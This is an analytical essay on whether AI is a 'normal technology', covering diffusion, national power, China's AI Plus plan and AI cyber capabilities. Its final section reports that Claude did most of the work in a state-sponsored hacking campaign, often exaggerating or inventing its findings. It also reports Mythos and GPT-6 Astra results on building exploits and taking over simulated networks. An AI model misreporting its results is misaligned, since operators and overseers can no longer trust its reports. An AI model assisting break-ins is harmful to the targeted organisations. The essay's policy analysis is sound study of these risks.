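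"AI as Normal Technology" instead recommends resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, which depends on placing defences close to where the harm would occur. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write a convincing email to a company's accountant. The model can't tell whether the request comes from a criminal or a marketing department, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop the criminal. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. The paper also recommends early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. It argues that most of these measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Open-weight releases are an exception, because they would spread defensive tools if AI is normal but make a superintelligence harder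 to contain. The paper therefore advises pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual way of weighing such choices, which is to multiply the harm of a catastrophe by its probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions about AI prove wrong. This is sensible when such a policy is available, but a trade ministry deciding whether to license a shipment of chips has to make some judgement about likelihood.

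Their later writing is less critical of chip controls. In May 2026 they argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such controls are a "modest" measure of a kind countries routinely use to protect a lead in innovation, and that reasonable people can disagree about them. They still think the controls do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They also still oppose heavier restrictions. As a precedent, they recall that the US government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid those rules, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

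Like Patel, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may give defenders some extra months. But they fear that governments will treat the delay as a substitute for investing in defences. They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium on which nuclear controls depend. Supporters of chip controls would reply that advanced chips are such a bottleneck.

### Effects that need few users

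The survey figures show why slow diffusion is reassuring about some of AI's effects but not others. The estimated productivity gain is a quarter of the share of work hours in which people used AI, which implies that AI raised output by about 25 percent during those hours. The national gain is small because those hours are a very small share of all hours worked. Even a tool that doubled output would raise the national total by only 2 percent if people used it for 2 percent of their hours.

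If a team of 20 hackers all use AI all day, they get the full gain immediately, however slowly the rest of the country adopts it. The same is true of a terrorist cell or a small unit inside an intelligence service. Economic growth, tax revenue and arms production depend on wide adoption, but stealing a rival's secrets or shutting down a pipeline may need only a few skilled users. Many military uses lie in between. An air force could give a planning tool to 50 staff officers within months and still need ten years to retrain its squadrons to fight differently.

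Slow diffusion is good evidence against sudden changes in national wealth, but weak evidence against sudden harm by a small group. Terrorists, for example, could use dynamite without waiting for the mining industry to reorganise around explosives. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that terrorists' use of dynamite helped bring about an expansion of government surveillance in the United States.

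The journalist Derek Thompson made a similar distinction in May 2026. He agreed that AI was affecting the economy much as earlier general-purpose technologies had, but he did not think its risks were normal. In his view, AI's dangers, unlike those of the earlier technologies, can emerge without its developers foreseeing them, and this may justify extraordinary measures, such as forbidding companies to sell some products.

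Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their best answer to the objection is that their case on misuse never relied on that process. It relies on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. They point out that defenders have long used bug-finding programs that far outperform any unaided person, and that anyone can download these. They still expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices to be at real risk during the transition, and recall that in the early days of internet worms, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

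This answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves a problem for defence, which does require organisational adoption. A hospital that receives a software fix has to test it, find a time when it can switch machines off, and install it on hundreds of devices, often without a security specialist on staff. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of slow institutional work when they explain why AI will take decades to transform the economy. If they are right about how slowly institutions adopt technology, attackers will often be ready before defenders, and governments have more reason to start early.

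Recent figures suggest that the gap between software makers and their customers is widening. According to the security writer Bruce Schneier, Microsoft's security updates fixed about 570 flaws in July, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, each a record at the time. He attributes the increase to AI tools for finding flaws. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI helps defenders, at least those who write the software. But a patch protects only the customers who install it, and attackers can use it to learn where the flaw was. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and about a hundred other organisations have warned in an open letter that the time available for patching is shrinking.

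Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept that defence will be slow unless governments act. They write that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government isn't known for being good at any of these. They suspect that restrictions on AI companies appeal to politicians partly because the executive branch can impose them alone. Their programme therefore depends on institutions that they themselves describe as slow. This doesn't make restrictions more effective, but comparing well-funded resilience with badly enforced restrictions would overstate the advantage of resilience.

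### Other criticisms

Some critics object mainly to the name. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* takes Narayanan to expect gradual progress over a few decades towards something very like AGI that could replace people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that. A more sympathetic piece in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, predicts "constructive misinterpretation" and notes that "normal" was meant as a contrast to the extraordinary claims of people who believe in AGI.

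Officials who take "normal" to mean "leave it alone" misread Narayanan and Kapoor, and the mistake can affect policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, Jordan Schneider says that the Trump administration saw AI as a normal technology until Mythos appeared, and that China's leaders still do. He means that they saw it as an exciting source of growth, and that the Republicans didn't want to regulate it. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, support regulating how people use AI, ask for transparency from developers of high-stakes systems and want heavy spending on defences.

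Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) makes the deeper criticism that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree. They mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations that its developers had apparently not anticipated. They conclude that unpredictability slows adoption, because careful organisations won't hand important decisions to a system they don't understand. This reasoning applies to a hospital, and probably to a general planning a strike, who needs to know what the system will do. It applies less well to a criminal who can launch 10,000 attacks and profit if 20 succeed.

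### How the predictions have fared

Early figures on jobs and growth fit the forecast, though less than two years of evidence cannot confirm a forecast about decades. In May 2026 Thompson cited average GDP growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. The Bennett School of Public Policy also found no collapse in employment by July, though it thought AI might be starting to affect young people looking for their first jobs. Narayanan often cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

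Narayanan and Kapoor have been less accurate about software. In 2025 they wrote that AI's impact on real-world programming was hard to measure but appeared modest, but engineers at some companies now write very little code by hand. The two remain sceptical of demonstrations. In May 2026 they and three colleagues used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to examine Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. Google also had not checked whether the agents copied one of the many simple operating systems that students have put online. The reviewers still accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

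AI has spread faster in software than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but software may be a special case, because a computer can check much of the work automatically and an error in a test version harms nobody. If so, the speed of adoption there tells us little about hospitals or courts. Software still matters more for security than its share of the economy suggests, because hackers use software to attack other software, and a few people using AI for this can do a lot of damage.

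They also made two specific predictions about the limits of AI. One was that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. By mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models were better than the median member of the public and about 20 percent worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Based on the trend, the institute projects that the models will match superforecasters around the middle of 2027. That would not refute the prediction, but further improvement could.

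The other prediction was that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. In one 2025 experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time when given personal details about its opponents. But people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests with low stakes, including one in which people could lose at most a £20 bonus that went to charity. A fair test would involve trying to persuade people to do themselves serious harm, which no ethics board would approve. The prediction will therefore probably go untested for some time, and counter-intelligence services worried about AI-assisted blackmail or recruitment should not count on it being right.

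## The case that adoption decides national power

Narayanan and Kapoor treat slow diffusion mostly as a reason for calm. But if a technology takes decades to spread, some countries will adopt it better than others, and those countries may end up richer and better armed. On this view, AI matters strategically even if nobody builds AGI, and the advantage goes to the country that uses AI most widely and competently, whether or not it invented the best models. People who hold this view agree with Mowshowitz that the stakes are high, and with Narayanan and Kapoor that the speed of diffusion determines how soon AI has its effects.

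### A marathon instead of a sprint

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, made this case in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), an article in the magazine Foreign Affairs. They object to treating AI as a race with one finish line, an idea familiar from Aschenbrenner that they found well established in Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill that would require the Pentagon to set up an AGI steering committee.

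Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Horowitz and Kahn think AGI is too poorly defined to guide policy. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) makes the same criticism. This is a fair objection to using AGI as a target, but a weaker reason to ignore what people fear about it. Mitre's question about a model equal to a million skilled programmers is precise enough to plan around, whether or not the model is called AGI.

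Horowitz and Kahn rely more on history. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but other people spent decades improving it before cars became common. The American company Ford dominated the early car market because of its production methods, not its engines, and companies in many countries eventually made large profits from cars. Electricity followed a similar course, and no single inventor or country captured the market or stopped others from innovating. These cases show that the inventor's country need not collect most of the gains. They are less useful for predicting how quickly AI will spread, because cars needed roads, filling stations and factories, whereas an office can use a new model over its existing internet connection.

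The essay's technical judgements have held up less well than its history. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2025 that the best language models still had many of the faults of 2022 models, including shallow reasoning and poor generalisation, and that GPT-5 looked like a normal advance. Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, which followed within a year, are hard to reconcile with that description. But someone could reject their view of the technology and still take their advice, because the better AI is, the more a country has to gain from using it well.

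Their advice begins with the government itself. They want public employees of all kinds to be trained, including on automation bias, the tendency to overestimate how accurate an automated system is. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic were offering agencies their models almost free. They also want Washington to replace old computer systems, open up data that departments keep from one another, and spend billions of dollars on procurement over a few years, especially at the Pentagon. Most of the uses they have in mind are routine, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, managing supply chains and handling purchasing paperwork.

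Horowitz and Kahn expect private firms to benefit too, because a large bureaucracy that made AI work would show them how and give suppliers a reliable customer. Firms seem to need the help, though the failure rates that Horowitz and Kahn cite are weak evidence of how well firms are adopting AI. They cite estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results, surveys in which 88 percent of pilots never reach production, and a projection by the consultancy Gartner that companies will scrap 40 percent of their AI agent deployments by 2027. But a company that cheaply tries ten uses, drops nine and keeps one that saves it a million dollars has done well despite a failure rate of 90 percent.

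Others made similar arguments that year. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued in a July article that the United States would not beat China simply because OpenAI's models scored higher than Kimi K2 or DeepSeek's models. Selina Xu and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote in the New York Times that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI, as Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* noted. According to Horowitz and Kahn, Schmidt had been saying at the start of that summer that AI was not hyped enough.

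### Ding: how great powers rise

A historical theory from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, supports this position. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it adopts general-purpose technologies across its whole economy than on its lead in a few industries, as the review in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* explains. Ding is arguing against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country becomes dominant by nearly monopolising innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. A government that believed leading-sector theory would try above all to own the world's best AI companies.

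The two theories call for different evidence. Leading-sector theorists expect most of the gains to come early, in the new industry itself, while it is growing fastest. Ding expects them decades later and in many industries, including old ones. Small manufacturers in Iowa, where he comes from, therefore matter more in his account than the valuation of a leading AI laboratory.

His explanation of how the United States overtook Britain around the start of the twentieth century shows the difference. The United States became the most productive large economy even though Germany had looked like a strong candidate for technological leadership. German companies dominated synthetic dyes, the kind of new, science-based industry that leading-sector theory focuses on, and ambitious American chemists trained at German universities.

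Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools, which cut and shape metal, and of the manufacturing methods built around them. American workshops had learned to make parts uniform enough to be interchangeable, and gunmakers were among the first to do so. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars could use similar tools and hire the same workers, so improvements spread from one trade to another. Germany's lead in dyes helped its wider economy less because fewer industries could use it.

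The method could spread because the country had many competent engineers, though fewer great scientists than Germany. American colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers. Manufacturers also agreed on standards for things like screw threads, so an engineer trained in one factory was useful in another. Ding calls such institutions "skill infrastructure". For AI, they might include a local college that teaches accountants to check a model's work, or a common format that lets hospitals use the same software.

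Ding also applies the theory to Japan. In the 1980s Japan led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that one reason it never did is that American businesses and universities were better at spreading the use of computers and training people to write software.

In his book, he examines how technology enabled Britain to lead, if technology drove its rise. He said in an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that the book does not offer an overarching explanation of why Britain became a great power. Other possible causes of America's rise include its enormous home market and plentiful raw materials, and three industrial revolutions are too few to separate the effects of such causes reliably. Rich countries also find it easier to buy and install new technology, so wide adoption may be partly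 a result of economic strength.

If Ding is right, AI's effects on national power will be large but slow. Suppose productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year in one country and 1.5 percent in its rival because the first uses AI better. After two years the first has gained only 2 percent on the second, which would make no difference in a crisis. After 30 years it has gained about 34 percent, enough to pay for a much larger navy if its leaders want one. A government that looked only for sudden changes in the balance of power would not notice this shift until it was hard to reverse.

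Waiting to adopt AI makes more sense for the software than for the skills needed to use it. AI tools keep getting better and cheaper, and a firm that built its procedures around a chatbot in 2024 may already have had to rebuild them around agents. But a country that waits until 2030 to buy a better model cannot also buy ten years of experience in using models.

### Horowitz: money and the ability to reorganise

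Economic strength helps in war only if armed forces can absorb what the economy produces. Horowitz studied this problem long before he wrote about AGI. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, his adoption-capacity theory is that to adopt a major military innovation, a state needs enough money to buy or build it and armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and operate.

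According to Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a military magazine's account of the book, the Soviet Union had ample funds and naval experts who had learned from Germany's experience, yet it never built an aircraft carrier comparable to the American ones. Part of the problem was organisational. A carrier crew has to launch and recover dozens of aircraft from a moving deck, sometimes at night and in bad weather. A shipyard can build the hull within a few years, but the carrier also needs pilots, deck crews and mechanics who have practised together for years, escort ships that can protect it far from home, and admirals willing to promote aviators.

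The theory also predicts who gains from an innovation. If it is expensive but suits existing habits, rich and established powers should do well, and poorer states may look for an ally that has it. If it is cheap but requires a different kind of organisation, newcomers can overtake the old powers because they have fewer habits to change. Horowitz found this pattern among terrorist groups. Several young organisations took up suicide bombing, which costs little, while older ones with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

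Much of AI looks like the cheap but disruptive kind of innovation, at least for those who use models without training them. A tax office can subscribe to a model in an afternoon. But to gain much from it, the office may have to combine records that its departments keep in incompatible formats, rewrite job descriptions, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Armed forces face the same difficulty on a larger scale. If the theory is right, the United States has reason to worry, because a dominant power with large, successful institutions has more to reorganise than most.

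Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. He was writing about narrow AI, systems built for a single task such as playing the board game Go, so his argument did not depend on AGI. He thought that if private companies drove progress, military uses might spread quickly and the first country to develop them would keep only a brief advantage. If armed forces could not easily adapt commercial products, leading powers such as the United States and China would keep their advantages for longer. Language models have so far spread quickly, as he thought commercial AI might. This strengthens Danzig's point that speed of use matters most when access is roughly equal.

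### China's targets

Horowitz and Kahn think China comes closer than the United States to following their advice. They say China is putting robots to work faster, and that its government, though it also invests in AGI, clearly emphasises the use of current and near-term systems. Their main example is the "AI Plus" initiative, which China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published in August 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases AI Plus Policy* explains that the plan succeeds "Internet Plus", a decade-old programme for using online connections to improve existing businesses. AI Plus covers science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government, and international cooperation.

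The plan's best-known figures are adoption of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Accounts differ on what these percentages measure. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, published in China's Science and Technology Daily, reported that AI applications would have more than 70 percent adoption in six priority areas. In the State Council's official text, the figures refer to the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents, but the text does not specify whether that means a share of people, households, firms or products.

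The missing definition makes a large difference. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council counts AI-powered phones and computers, internet-connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearable gadgets as smart devices. If owning one AI-powered phone is enough, China could get close to 70 percent as people replace their old phones, without any factory changing how it works. If the target means that 70 percent of firms have agents doing real work, it is extremely ambitious for a deadline two years after the announcement.

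It also makes progress hard to judge. The China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that counts internet users, estimated that 515 million people, or 36.5 percent of the population, were using generative AI in June 2025, two months before the plan came out. That is a rough baseline for individual use, but it counts people rather than devices or agents, so even a much higher figure today would not show whether China will meet the 2027 target.

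The State Council's methods are more informative than its percentages. The council tells agencies to train workers, set up centres where industries can try out AI, use government purchasing to support the technology, and improve the rules for tolerating failed trials. The last measure matters because officials who expect punishment for a failed project will avoid risky ones. Follow-on plans go into more detail. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, also translated by CSET, covers schools and universities, where Ding's theory suggests much of the contest will take place. Whether the 1,000 model firms help will depend on how many others copy them, and officials could easily focus on the model firms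 while the rest change very little.

Ding's own research gives another reason for doubt. In a 2023 article, he argued that China was much better at producing innovations than at spreading them through its economy, a gap he called its "diffusion deficit". If that is still true, AI Plus may be an attempt to correct a weakness, and Horowitz and Kahn may have read too much into it. The plan shows that China's government wants adoption, but the Soviet navy also wanted carriers and struggled to adopt them.

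Commercial pressure may matter as much as government plans. The Chinese AI company Zhipu gets more than 60 percent of its revenue from installing AI for businesses, according to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy*, so it has good reason to make its models work in ordinary firms. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, earns roughly 70 percent of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad. Those sales bring in money and perhaps influence, but by Ding's reasoning the productivity gains go to the customers' countries.

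### American use, and what comes of it

In the US Census Bureau's regular surveys, about 18 percent of American firms said they used AI in November 2025 and about 22 percent in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, about 6 percentage points a year, the share would reach 70 percent in 2034. But growth probably won't be steady. Innovations often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' review of Horowitz's book. Two readings are too few to show where on that curve American firms are.

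The 22 percent and China's 70 percent measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that America is far behind. The American figure is a Census survey result about firms, while the Chinese one is a target that may refer mainly to devices. The Census figure is also a poor measure of how much of the country's work involves AI, because it gives a bakery with six employees the same weight as a bank with 60,000, and a firm can answer yes because one manager drafts letters with a chatbot.

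Even heavy use may not produce much of value. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, so the public did not seem to want the extra software.

Much of the gain in coding is lost before release because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose it is a third of the work behind each release, and AI lets programmers do that third 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180 percent). Each release then takes about 79 percent as long as before, so the team can put out about 27 percent more of them. Deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval still take as long as they did. To gain much more, firms would have to speed up those steps too, which usually means reorganising,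 as factory owners had to do before they benefited much from electric motors.

The missing downloads are a different problem. People have limited time to try new software, and a faster team can still build something nobody wants. The study covers only one industry, and software that a company writes for its own staff may be valuable even if nobody downloads it. But the study suggests that governments should be wary of measuring AI adoption by counting users or the amount of text and code that models produce, because a ministry could meet such targets without getting any better at its job.

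### Is there really a choice?

The obvious objection is that a country cannot adopt AI widely without good models and a lot of chips to run them. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, doubts that either America or China can achieve lasting dominance. But he writes in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 percent. This helps American companies train larger models and bear the enormous cost of answering customers' requests. If every office in China began using agents all day, Chinese providers might not have enough chips to meet demand.

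Better models also make new uses possible. Suppose an AI agent must complete 20 steps to process an insurance claim, and one wrong step ruins the result. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it will finish only about 36 percent of claims correctly, and the insurer will probably keep its staff. At 99 percent per step, it will get about 82 percent right, and the insurer can use it with people checking the results. An improvement that looks small on a benchmark can therefore decide whether anyone adopts a product, so frontier research contributes to adoption even when it isn't aimed at a particular industry.

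China's government seems to be pursuing widespread adoption without leaving the frontier to the United States. Alongside the 70 percent adoption target, the State Council's AI Plus plan calls for stronger basic models, more efficient training and inference, domestic AI chips and very large computing clusters.

Horowitz and Kahn concede much of this. They do not want officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they say that some of the best policies for using AI today will also bring more advanced systems sooner. Their examples are the research and technology investment in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act and spending on the power supply. They also support a national pool of computing equipment for university researchers. But they oppose pursuing AGI at the expense of near-term adoption. They warn that without adoption, the United States could keep making the world's most sophisticated models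 and still fall behind countries that use AI better.

That reply is convincing where one investment serves both purposes, as a new power station does, but less helpful where the purposes compete. A company that moves a tenth of its chips from serving customers to training will have its next model sooner, but its customers may face higher prices or tighter usage limits until then. An official who spends the year on an AGI steering committee can't spend that time improving the department's records. Horowitz and Kahn would favour the customers and the records, though they do not say how large a lead in models the country should be willing to give up.

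The answer depends partly on how quickly good models become available to everyone. In July 2026, Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* judged Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be about level with Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before. Kimi K3 was cheaper, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it, though the best American models still led on broader measures. If followers can regularly get models this close to the best, a country slightly behind in research can still get most of what its offices and factories need. It also needs chips to run the models, and access to computing power depends on domestic rules as well as trade policy. The same newsletter reported that New York state had just imposed a one-year moratorium on very large new data centres.

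Most countries have less to decide, because they could not afford to train a leading model. They can still train their people and modernise their records, and Ding's theory implies that some of them could benefit greatly from doing so. Their main risk is dependence. A country that runs its tax system on a closed foreign model has to consider what it would do if the provider withdrew the model, while one that uses an open-weight model needs its own computers and people who can maintain the system. Both kinds of preparation cost money, and neither would show up in a count of AI users.

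## Cyber attack and defence

The argument that AI's present capabilities matter for national security is most likely to hold for cyber operations, because these don't depend on wide adoption of AI. Even there, it holds only if models can break into computer systems and this ability changes what attackers achieve.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets somebody do something its owner never meant to allow, such as read another customer's messages. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch repairs it. A vulnerability is called a zero-day while the software's maker doesn't know about it, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. A break-in usually takes more than one exploit. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, lists five stages: scouting the target, getting in, staying hidden, moving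 to the machines that matter, and producing an effect, such as copying a file or cutting off power.

### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a spying campaign that used the company's Claude model against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and has confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

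Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets, approved each move from scouting to attack, and decided what to steal. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way into a network, and its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving permission. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in theory run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything.

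This is one company's account of the misuse of its own product. Anthropic does not name the victims or compare the results with what a human team would have achieved against the same targets. State hackers were breaking into technology companies and government agencies long before they had AI, so the campaign is better evidence that AI saves labour than that it lets hackers break into targets they couldn't before. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups could now attempt something similar, but the group it caught was well funded and professionally run.

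The attackers also depended on an American company's servers, so Anthropic could watch them, ban their accounts and warn the organisations they had targeted. No one could have monitored them in the same way if they had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The model in the 2025 campaign was much weaker than Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general release. The company instead started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos so they can fix important software before attackers have a similar tool. About 50 partners took part in the first month. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

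*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reports that the company's Mythos model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The search that uncovered it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos, working from the same flaws, succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

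Carlini and colleagues say they did not train Mythos to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, any company that builds a better programming model will probably also get a better hacking model, whether or not it wants one.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. The researchers published digital fingerprints of some withheld reports so that people can later confirm that Anthropic had them at the time. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases, though Anthropic was paying them.

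Better confirmation came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had to fix the bugs Mythos found in it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 271 security bugs that the model found and Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

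A bug with a high rating would not necessarily have let an attacker take over the browser. Firefox has several layers of protection, so an attacker would usually have to combine several exploits. Mozilla generally didn't build exploits to see which bugs would have worked. Its engineers also saw Mythos repeatedly try and fail to get past a defence they had added after earlier reports from human researchers.

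It is disputed how much of this was new with Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, estimated from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting flaws, that Mythos was 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It could not establish a similar jump in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but those organisations were also searching much harder. Glasswing alone offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

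The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already searched their code with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in the code and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying it is simply untrue that Mythos finds more than other models do.

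If Epoch AI is right, the AI improvement with the strongest evidence is in writing exploits, the skill that attackers need most. Defenders can patch a flaw without writing an exploit for it. But a working exploit does help them by proving that a reported flaw is real, which saves maintainers from investigating false alarms.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models with exercises it designs itself, so its results don't depend on a developer's choice of examples. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged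 16 steps.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs pumps and turbines.

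These networks were easier to attack than most real ones a government would care about. AISI had already given the model access to them, nobody was defending them, and they lacked many common security tools. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

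The lack of alarms could matter a great deal over 32 steps. Suppose each step had a 5 percent chance of alerting a guard who then cut off the intruder. Even an intruder who never made a technical mistake would get through all 32 steps only about 19 percent of the time. Those odds might be good enough for a criminal gang with thousands of possible victims but too low for a spy agency that wants one particular network and would put its owner on guard by failing.

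AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete without help, measured by the time an expert would need. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would nearly triple at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, though AISI says it can't yet tell whether progress has become permanently faster.

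The exact rate is somewhat uncertain because AISI timed human experts on only a little more than a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how good it is. AISI also limits how much text the models can process on each task, which makes them look worse than they are. It found that recent models benefit most when it relaxes the limit.

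### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it can build working zero-day exploits for attacking well-defended systems remotely, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins. It counts as "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human guidance, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

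OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met that threshold, the first of its models to do so. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had planted in the test. In tests run by experts, it also built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

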